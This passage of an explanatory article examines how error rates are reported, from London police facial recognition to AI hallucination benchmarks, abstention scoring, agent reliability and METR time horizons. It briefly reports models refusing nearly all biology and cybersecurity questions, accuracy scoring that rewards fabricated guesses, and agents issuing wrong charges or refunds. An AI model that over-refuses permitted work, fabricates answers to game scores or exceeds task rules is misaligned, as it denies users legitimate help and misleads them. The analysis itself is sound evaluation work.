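Police forces usually calculate the false alert rate by dividing the number of false alerts by the number of faces scanned. The British Transport Police's policy defines the rate this way and suggests that it should be 0.1% or less in most scenarios. If the Met's rate had been exactly 0.1% in 2024–25, it would have had about 3,100 false alerts alongside its 2,067 correct ones. It would have met the guideline even though about 60% of its alerts were wrong.

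The Met's 2026 record uses the same definition. At Cricklewood Broadway on 3 August, the cameras scanned about 3,500 people and produced six alerts, one of them false. The record gives a false alert rate of 0.028%, although an officer who acted on all six alerts would have had the wrong person once. For Uxbridge on 1 October, the record gives 0.00008% for one false alert among 12,308 faces. The correct figure is 0.008%, a hundred times higher. Readers are unlikely to notice this kind of error when every rate starts with several zeros.

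The wording can make this worse. The British Transport Police answer the question "How accurate is the system?" by telling passengers that, in the Met's experience, about 1 in 230,000 "recognitions" is incorrect. The 230,000 must be faces scanned, because the Met gets only two or three thousand alerts a year. But most people would take a "recognition" to mean that the system has reported a match.

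The reported share of false alerts can also be too low if unchecked alerts are counted as true. The Met's 2026 record lists about 50 alerts as true but "unconfirmed", presumably because no officer checked who the person was. If all of them were false, the share of false alerts would be 2.3% instead of 0.6%. Even in this worst case the share is fairly low, but a publisher should state how many alerts someone checked.

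### Missed people, thresholds and watchlists

Both rates leave out the people on the watchlist who walked past without an alert. Police can't count them in ordinary use, because nobody knows they were there. Under the British Transport Police's policy, testers put volunteers on a special watchlist, send them past the cameras and count how often the system recognises them. This gives the system's sensitivity. The policy requires the force to report it along with the false alert rate, but the Met's 2026 record has no column for it.

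The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes such a test, though the system came from a different supplier than the one used in the two London deployments. During five police deployments in 2022, 401 volunteers walked past the cameras, and the laboratory later ran the recordings through Corsight's software. At a threshold that some forces have used, the software recognised the volunteers 89% of the time. If the Met's system did equally well, it would have had about 255 misses alongside its 2,067 correct alerts. The real number of misses could be higher, because the testers had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones.

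A higher threshold reduces false alerts but increases misses, so a force can make either number look good at the expense of the other. A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because each added face is one more that a stranger might resemble. The National Physical Laboratory estimated one false alert per 57,000 passers-by with 1,800 faces on the list and one per 5,700 with 18,000, at the same sensitivity. But a longer list also contains more people to find. If the added people are as likely to walk past as those already on it, correct alerts increase tenfold along with false ones, and the share of alerts that are correct stays the same.

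### Who is wrongly flagged, and what happens to them

Eight of the ten people the Met's system wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met said the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether that is right depends on who walked past the cameras. If half of them were black, and the system was equally likely to flag anyone wrongly, eight or more of the ten would be black about 5% of the time. If a quarter were black, this would happen about once in 2,400 times. The Met can't easily find out the proportion afterwards, because it deletes the data of everyone who doesn't trigger an alert. The National Physical Laboratory points out that the make-up of the watchlist can also affect which groups get more false alerts.

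In the laboratory's test of the Corsight system, differences in false alerts between groups were statistically significant at a threshold of 50. At 55, only three volunteers had a false alert, even with a watchlist of 180,000 images, and at 61 nobody did. A high threshold therefore reduces false alerts, but leaves so few that testers can hardly tell whether one group gets more than another.

The consequences for those ten people seem to have been mild. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested nobody because of a false alert.

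A false alert can have worse consequences. In February 2024, before the period in that report, the system wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime community worker. Officers held Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded fingerprint scans and threatened an arrest, although Thompson had shown them several identity documents, according to the South East Londoner. A high positive predictive value may add to this danger, because officers who find that 199 in 200 alerts are right have good reason to doubt a person who says an alert is wrong.

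### What the police and Big Brother Watch count

The Met publicly defends its use of live facial recognition by comparing false alerts with the number of faces scanned. Its 2025 announcement called a false alert rate of 0.0003%, based on more than three million faces, "exceptionally low" and described the technology as effective and accurate. It also cited the 962 arrests, more than a quarter of them for offences involving violence against women and girls. After winning a court case in 2026 over whether its use of the cameras was lawful, the force made the same comparison in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, reporting 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in 2025.

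This denominator is the right one for someone who just wants to walk down the street. The chance that the cameras will wrongly pick out a given passer-by is tiny, and the Met is entitled to say so. But judging an alert requires the share of alerts that are false, and the Met would lose little by giving that figure too. The South East Londoner reports that it fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, which is better evidence of improvement than another tiny error rate per passer-by.

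Big Brother Watch criticised the station trial for producing one false alert and no correct ones. The British Transport Police replied that officers had made 13 arrests during the deployments, but said that none resulted from a facial match and excluded the arrests from the performance data. Including them would have made the trial look far more successful than it was.

Big Brother Watch (2025) uses different denominators in its criticism of the Met. It called it disturbing that 80% of the people wrongly flagged were black, which is a share of ten false alerts. It also objected that most people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. The Met's figures are consistent with that, since 962 arrests are 46% of 2,077 alerts, but an alert without an arrest need not be an error. The watchlist includes people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders, and officers may stop them just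 to check that they are keeping to their conditions. The group also objects to scanning millions of people who are not suspected of anything, and that objection doesn't depend on an error rate.

Police in Western Australia published nine incorrect facial recognition alerts as an error rate of "0.00065%", a calculation that the group Civil Liberties Australia disputes, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). The nine incorrect alerts were 3.1% of the trial's 292 alerts.

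### What a detector's publisher can report

A police force that runs its own cameras can publish the number of faces scanned, alerts, confirmed errors and unchecked alerts, so readers can work out whichever share they need. It should also publish the sensitivity measured in a test with volunteers, the threshold and the size of the watchlist. It doesn't need to know the base rate to report what share of its alerts were right, because its officers can check them.

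A company that sells a detector to others is in a different position. It can measure sensitivity and the false positive rate on a suitable test set, but the base rate belongs to the customer. One university may have set an essay that tempts half its students to use AI, while another runs a supervised exam in which almost nobody can. If the company tests on equal numbers of human and AI texts and advertises that "98% of flags are right", the claim will be true of its test and false for most of its customers. It would do better to publish both rates and a table like this one, which applies Bayes' formula to the essay detector:

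| Share of essays that are AI-written | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

Customers often don't know which row applies to them, since finding out who used AI is the reason they bought the detector. They can make a rough estimate from the share of essays it flags:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

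At the second university, the detector flagged 392 of 10,000 essays, or 3.92%, which implies that (3.92 − 2) ÷ (98 − 2) = 2% of the essays are AI-written. But when the base rate is low, this estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If the detector wrongly flags 3% of this university's human-written essays instead of the advertised 2%, the same 392 flags imply that about 1% of essays are AI-written, and only about a quarter of the flags are right.

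## Serious errors, minor errors and declined answers

Sensitivity and the false positive rate separate a detector's misses from its false alarms, but neither reflects how serious each error is. Accuracy likewise counts all of a chatbot's wrong answers equally, although some can do far more harm than others. If the electricity supplier's chatbot gets an office's closing time wrong by half an hour, a customer may waste a trip, but if it tells someone that a fallen power line is safe to touch, that person may die.

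### Weighing errors by the harm they do

The severity of an error is how much harm it does if someone acts on it. An evaluator can include severity by giving each type of error a cost:

expected harm = sum over error types of (rate × cost)

Suppose a minor error costs 1 and a serious one 100, and three chatbots each answer 1,000 questions.

| | Accuracy | Minor errors | Serious errors | Total harm |
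|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 95% | 49 | 1 | 149 |
| Chatbot B | 95% | 30 | 20 | 2,030 |
| Chatbot C | 93% | 70 | 0 | 70 |

A and B are equally accurate, but B causes almost 14 times as much harm. C is the least accurate and causes the least harm.

The weight of 100 for a serious error is a judgement, and someone else might have chosen 10 or 10,000. A does less harm than B whenever a serious error is more harmful than a minor one. C does less harm than A only if a serious error is more than 21 times as harmful as a minor one. The exact weight doesn't matter if the serious errors are about fallen power lines, because hardly anyone would set it below 21, but it might matter if they are about late-payment fees. An evaluator who publishes the counts for each type of error lets readers apply their own weights.

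In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check notes that an AI model had drafted from consultations. The clinicians classed an error as major if it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise. They found made-up content in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, and 84 of these errors (44%) were major. The notes also left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, and 286 of these omissions (17%) were major. Made-up content was therefore more likely to be major, but omissions produced more than three times as many major errors. The number of major errors depends on the clinicians' judgement, and two doctors may classify the same error differently.

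### Net benefit and who sets the weights

Medical statisticians use a measure called net benefit to weigh false alarms against misses. It subtracts the false alarms from the correct alerts, after scaling them down by an exchange rate:

net benefit = (correct alerts − false alarms × exchange rate) ÷ number of cases

The exchange rate comes from a decision doctors already make. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is at least 10% is willing to do up to nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer. The harm of an unnecessary biopsy therefore counts as one-ninth of the benefit of finding a cancer.

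The fraud program from the first section caught 8 frauds in 1,000 claims and raised 99 false alarms. If the insurer is willing to check 19 honest claims to catch one fraud, the program's net benefit per 1,000 claims is 8 − 99/19, or about 2.8, the same as a program that catches 2.8 frauds and raises no false alarms. If the insurer will check only nine honest claims per fraud, the net benefit is 8 − 99/9 = −3, and the insurer would be better off without the program. The program that never flags anything, which was 99% accurate, has a net benefit of zero however many honest claims the insurer is willing to check.

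At the other extreme, if missing one fraud is worse than checking about 445 honest claims, the insurer should ignore the program and check every claim. Decision curve analysis plots the program's net benefit over a range of exchange rates, alongside the net benefit of checking every claim and of checking none. Readers can find the exchange rate they think is right and see which option has the highest net benefit.

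Statistics can't determine how many false alarms should count as much as one missed fraud, and the people affected may disagree. The insurer loses money on each fraud its program misses, while an honest customer waits for payment after each false alarm. If the insurer alone decides how to weigh these errors, it has little reason to count the customer's wait.

Choosing how to weight errors is harder for a public benchmark, because its designers don't know who will use the system or for what. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) accept that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect its likely harm, but they call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They propose instead that the test instructions state a fixed penalty, even a somewhat arbitrary one. All models are then scored by the same known rule,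 but the score no longer measures anybody's actual losses. That seems reasonable for comparing models, but a hospital or benefits office deciding whether to use one still has to choose its own weights, and it should publish them.

### The "severe hallucination rate" of Pieces Technologies

A figure that counts only severe errors can mislead as badly as an accuracy figure if the publisher doesn't explain what "severe" means.

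Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment for the staff who look after them. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same figure. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from an AI model.

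Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated these claims under the state's consumer-protection law. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software and feeding it patient data in real time. In September 2024, Paxton announced a settlement. According to the Texas Attorney General's press release (2024), the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate" and could have misled hospitals about how well and how safely the products worked. The press release includes no corrected rate.

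It also doesn't define "severe" or state what the 100,000 were. At that rate, 5.4 million summaries would contain 54 severe hallucinations if the 100,000 were summaries, or 1,080 if they were sentences and each summary had 20. Either way, confirming a rate that low would require checking hundreds of thousands of summaries or sentences.

The definition of a severe error could matter even more than the denominator. Suppose an AI summary gives the wrong dose of a drug and a nurse notices in time. A company that grades errors by the harm they could have caused would call this severe, while one that grades them by the harm they did cause would not. Both could advertise a "severe hallucination rate", but the second company's would be much lower even if their software were identical.

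The settlement addresses this problem. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, for the next five years, whenever Pieces uses a metric to describe its AI's output in marketing, it must disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations and about uses that could do harm. Pieces does not have to explain its metrics if it hires an independent auditor whose findings support its claims. That option seems weaker, because hospitals would learn that someone had checked the number but not necessarily what it measures.

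Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) describes the company's objections to Paxton's announcement. Pieces said that the agreement never mentions the safety of its products and that there is no evidence of any risk to the public. It said the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates under its own severity classification, which had taken several years to build. It also said that the industry has no common classification for errors in summaries of hospital care.

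Pieces was right that the settlement doesn't prove its rate was false. Its point about safety is less convincing, because WilmerHale's summary of the agreement includes a duty to disclose risks to patients, such as physical injury from inaccurate output. The lack of a common classification is a reason to publish the definition, since a hospital can't look up what "severe" means if every company decides for itself.

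### What accuracy hides about declined answers

A chatbot can avoid an error altogether by abstaining. Accuracy usually hides this, because neither a wrong answer nor a declined one is correct.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the results of two of its models on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions that Oumi later used to test Google:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
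|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy across all questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right, so users could trust an answer from o4-mini much less.

If a wrong answer counts as 1 unit of harm and a declined answer as *d*, the expected harm per 100 questions is 26 + 52*d* for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75 + *d* for o4-mini. These are equal when *d* is about 0.96, so o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who thinks "I don't know" is nearly as bad as a false answer, or worse.

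### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that accuracy scores are one reason chatbots keep making things up. They trace the first errors to a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern a model could learn. They predict that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong before any further training.

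Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but scoring by accuracy discourages this. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that declines gets nothing, so even an unlikely guess can only help its score. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so over time they may favour models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its marking guide an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

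A later version of the work, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tests part of this argument. The researchers had four leading models of the time answer every SimpleQA question twice, judge whether the two answers agreed, and decline if they didn't. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. The other three models also gave fewer wrong answers and lost some accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected this method for all four models.

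This shows that accuracy can count against a useful change, but not how many such changes developers have rejected. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on this benchmark, so accuracy on one test evidently doesn't decide every release.

### Scores that subtract points for wrong answers

The usual remedy, long used in school examinations, is to give one point for a correct answer and none for a declined one, and to subtract a penalty *L* for a wrong one. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with 9 it is 90%.

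In the Nature experiment, the researchers also told the models how they would mark the answers. The models declined more often when the penalty for an error was higher, and the remedy now improved their scores at every penalty, including zero. But without the remedy, all four models were so overconfident at penalties of 3 and 9 that they scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of test has a drawback, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering.

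The best-known current score of this type comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on 42 subjects, from law to software engineering. The models have no internet access, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The score sets the penalty at 1:

score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

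When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, having answered 36% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered 39% correctly but scored lower because they guessed more.

Scores have since risen a great deal. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed questions most models had begun to get right, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between the two implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong and about 9% were declined or only partly right.

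These results still depend on the penalty. With the same answers, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 43 if the penalty were 3 and about −29 if it were 9, though a model that knew about the higher penalty might decline more often. A score of 67 is therefore little help to someone for whom one false answer outweighs nine correct ones.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 gave a wrong answer to about 12% of all questions and failed to answer about 21% correctly, so its rate is about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that an earlier model's hallucination rate "climbs to 50 percent". Because of the name, many readers will take this to mean that half of the model's answers are false.

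None of these scores accounts for severity, since a wrong date in a history question lowers the score as much as a wrong drug dose. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, another Artificial Analysis test, comes closer. It has 120 legal tasks and gives no credit for work that contains a "material" hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion. As with "severe", readers need to know what the graders count as material.

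### Systems that decline too often

One objection to rewarding abstention is that it can make a useless system look safe. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models at launch. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

The zero is defensible if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, because a model with more wrong answers than right ones is then worse than no model at all. But the score leaves out the harm of declining, which depends on what else the person can do. The supplier's chatbot can pass a billing question to an employee, so a customer told "I don't know" loses a few minutes. Someone with chest pain at night who can't reach a doctor may suffer much greater harm.

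The hallucination rate is easier to game than the overall score, so anyone using it to choose a model should also look at the model's accuracy. A model that got 5 questions in 100 right, 8 wrong and declined the other 87 would have a hallucination rate of about 8%, far better than Claude Fable 5.2's, but would be almost useless. Small models do rank near the top on this measure. In version 1.1 of the benchmark, two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. On an older version, Artificial Analysis lists another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, first at 1%.

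Making models more cautious can also reduce the number of correct answers they give. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a test in which instructions to abstain stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from making anything up, but both models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. These are old models, and the test had only 50 items. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers instead rewarded models for abstaining during training. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

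A model can give fewer wrong answers without giving fewer correct ones if it gets better at detecting which of its answers are wrong and withholds those. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

Chatbots also decline questions for reasons other than uncertainty. Claude Fable 5 refused many science questions under its safety rules and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI therefore published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI also found that the model refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. The first set of scores is more useful to a customer who gets the older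 model's answer automatically, and the second to a biologist who needs Claude Fable 5 itself.

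## Repeated use, long tasks and statistical uncertainty

The two assistants in the first section each processed 100 types of order every day with 90% accuracy. One always failed on the same ten types. If the other fails on a random ten each day, their average accuracy stays equal however long the test lasts, but someone who relies on one for eight days gets very different service from someone who relies on the other.

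### Succeeding on every try

Suppose two AI assistants handle the same 100 types of order each day for eight days, and both average 90% accuracy. The first always fails on the same 10 types, so it gets the other 90 right on all eight days. The second has a 90% chance of getting any given type right each day, independent of the other days, so its chance of getting that type right on all eight is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

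| | Always fails the same ten | Fails a random ten |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one try | 90% | 90% |
| Right on all eight tries | 90% | 43% |
| Right at least once in eight tries | 90% | almost 100% |

Researchers call success on all of *k* tries pass^k, and success on at least one of them pass@k. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for AI agents, introduced pass^k for customer service, where a failed attempt reaches the customer. AI agents are systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a customer database.

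To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task several times and calculates the proportion of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds on six of eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 54%. The tester then averages the results across tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that every run has to start fresh. If the agent refunds an order in the first run and the refund stays in the database, the second run is a different task.

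In the original τ-bench results, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single try but only 25% on all eight tries. If every try at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, the rate for all eight would have been about 2%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that a hidden cause shared by repeated tries can only raise pass^k, the rate of success on all k tries, above this prediction. It recommends treating a large gap as a sign that the tries are not independent. The likely cause here is that some tasks were easy for GPT-4o and others were nearly impossible.

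The two names are easy to confuse. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports GPT-4o's 25% as "pass@8", which by the usual definition would mean that GPT-4o succeeded at least once in eight tries on only a quarter of the tasks.

Newer models are also inconsistent on some tests. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 26 of the 48 tasks in one group at least once in three tries, but only 15 all three times. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent on another group of tasks, solving each one either every time or never.

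Consistency can also change when a developer updates a system. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) identifies the tasks an agent completes on every run, then uses a statistical test to compare how many tasks an update adds to that group with how many it removes. If an update fixes ten tasks and breaks ten others, average accuracy may not change, even though the system has become less reliable for a business that depends on the broken ones.

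### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues measured the four parts of reliability described earlier (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions five ways, made tools fail at random, changed data formats, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

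They needed a measure of consistency that doesn't simply rise with accuracy. For each task, they took the share *p* of runs that succeeded and calculated

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The assistant that always fails on the same ten orders would score 1, and the one that fails at random would score 0.64. An agent that fails every task would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

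Deliberate randomness in the models' word choice doesn't fully explain the low consistency mentioned in the first section, because the researchers turned that randomness off wherever the developer allowed. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

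Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. This matters for public claims because customers' requests aren't worded like benchmark instructions.

The newest models' confidence estimates were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched their actual success rate. But if an agent reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them, it is perfectly calibrated and its user still can't tell which results to check. The researchers therefore also measured how well confidence separated successes from failures. That separation generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones.

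Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three parts. An average would obscure the catastrophic damage an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves safely the other 99%. On τ-bench, the most common rule violations were wrong charges or refunds. However, an AI model judged the violations, and the team tried only one software setup per benchmark, so another setup might have given different results.

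### Errors that add up over a long task

An agent may need dozens of steps to finish one task, and a single wrong step can spoil the result. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. For 200 steps, the chance falls to 13%. A small improvement in the success rate per step, from 99% to 99.8%, raises the chance of completing 50 steps without an error from 60% to 90%.

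Steps are rarely independent. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks, which are easy, and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 99% per step, but it now completes 68% of 50-step tasks, because the errors are concentrated in fewer tasks. Errors can also cause further errors. An agent that opens the wrong customer's account in step 3 will probably do the wrong thing in step 4. The run already contained an error by then, but each further mistake makes recovery harder.

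Checking for errors during a task can greatly increase the share of long tasks an agent completes. If a check catches nine of every ten errors and the agent then corrects them, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the agent completes 95% of 50-step tasks instead of 60%. The check has to come before the error takes effect. Checking a payment the day after it goes out, for example, is too late to stop it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* therefore adds two qualities for agents that act on the outside world: whether the system can recover from errors and whether people can control it.

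*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* measures coverage, the share of required checks that ran before their deadline. It warns that coverage doesn't show whether the checks were any good, and recommends that evaluators report it separately for each type of requirement. If an agent checks the formatting of 20 invoices but skips the one check of a bank account number, its overall coverage is 95%.

The same paper recommends reporting the cost of each success, including the cost of failed attempts, recovery and human review. If each attempt costs $2 to run and $10 for a person to review, and 60% of attempts succeed, each success costs an average of $12 ÷ 0.6 = $20. A developer who left out the cost of review would advertise $3.33.

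### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which an agent would succeed at a stated rate. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

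A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The gap arises because some short tasks are hard and some long ones are easy, so the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. An agent that completed every task under two hours and failed every longer one would have a two-hour horizon at both rates. If GPT-5 had made errors at a constant rate per minute of work, its 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes, which is longer than the actual 25.

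Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% success would give a horizon of about 30 seconds, but that number is unreliable. In a note for METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors writes that the available tasks can't support a 99% horizon. Even the 80% horizon depends partly on results for much longer tasks, because one simple curve is fitted to all the tasks. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, the curve can flatten and lower its 80% horizon.

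The length of tasks that AI models can finish has grown quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

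Faisal's title shows how public accounts of the measure can leave out its conditions. Neither the title nor the article gives the success rate for the week-long horizon, and METR's headline version of the measure uses 50%. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so a week-long horizon does not mean that the agent works alone for a week.

Tasks of the same length can also differ widely in how reliably a model completes them, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean the model has an even chance on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks it always completed could delegate those with some confidence, but the horizon doesn't show which they are.

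The tasks are mostly self-contained jobs in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results a program can check. METR notes that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. The people who set the times also lacked a regular employee's background knowledge, so "a week" is closer to a new freelancer's week. The November update added open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

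AI companies' own work shows weaker results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines coding agents inside the company. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a real task can be before the success rate falls below 80%. Faisal gives the resulting lengths.

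| Tasks | Success rate | Task length in human time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, GPT-5 (2025) | 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| METR's tasks, GPT-5 (2025) | 80% | 25 minutes |
| METR's tasks, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Not stated by Faisal | About a working week |
| OpenAI's in-house research tasks (2026) | 46% | 2 to 4 hours |
| OpenAI's in-house tasks (2026) | 80% | About 16 minutes |
| Google's in-house tasks (2026) | 80% | About 9 minutes |

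Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times Google's. Those estimates are extrapolated from another capability score rather than measured by METR, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If 15 of every 100 in-house tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 80 of the other 85, or 94%, to reach 80% overall. Still, these errors would have to be enormous to close a gap of more than thirtyfold, so real work is probably much harder for agents than METR's tidy tasks of the same length.

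METR's time horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise even on its own tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than the estimate for any one model.

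However, equal multiples on the chart are not equally difficult to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

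### What a confidence interval covers

METR at least publishes its intervals. Many accuracy figures come without one, although it takes only a short calculation. A question scored right or wrong has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy, and averaging over *n* independent questions divides that variance by *n*. The square root is the standard error, and 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score give the 95% interval:

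95% interval = *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If a model scores 91% on all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, the standard error is √(0.91 × 0.09 ÷ 4,326) = 0.0044, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.9 percentage points. Oumi's 91% score for Google's AI Overviews was based on only 1,609 summaries, so its interval is wider, at about ±1.4 points.

Both intervals are narrow, but they show only how much the score could vary by chance with a different set of similar questions. Miller (2024) derives the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* by assuming that the questions are drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population. For SimpleQA, that population is other short factual questions that OpenAI's writers might have collected in the same way. If Google's summaries were right about only 70% of medical questions, adding another 4,000 SimpleQA questions would narrow the interval without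 revealing the problem.

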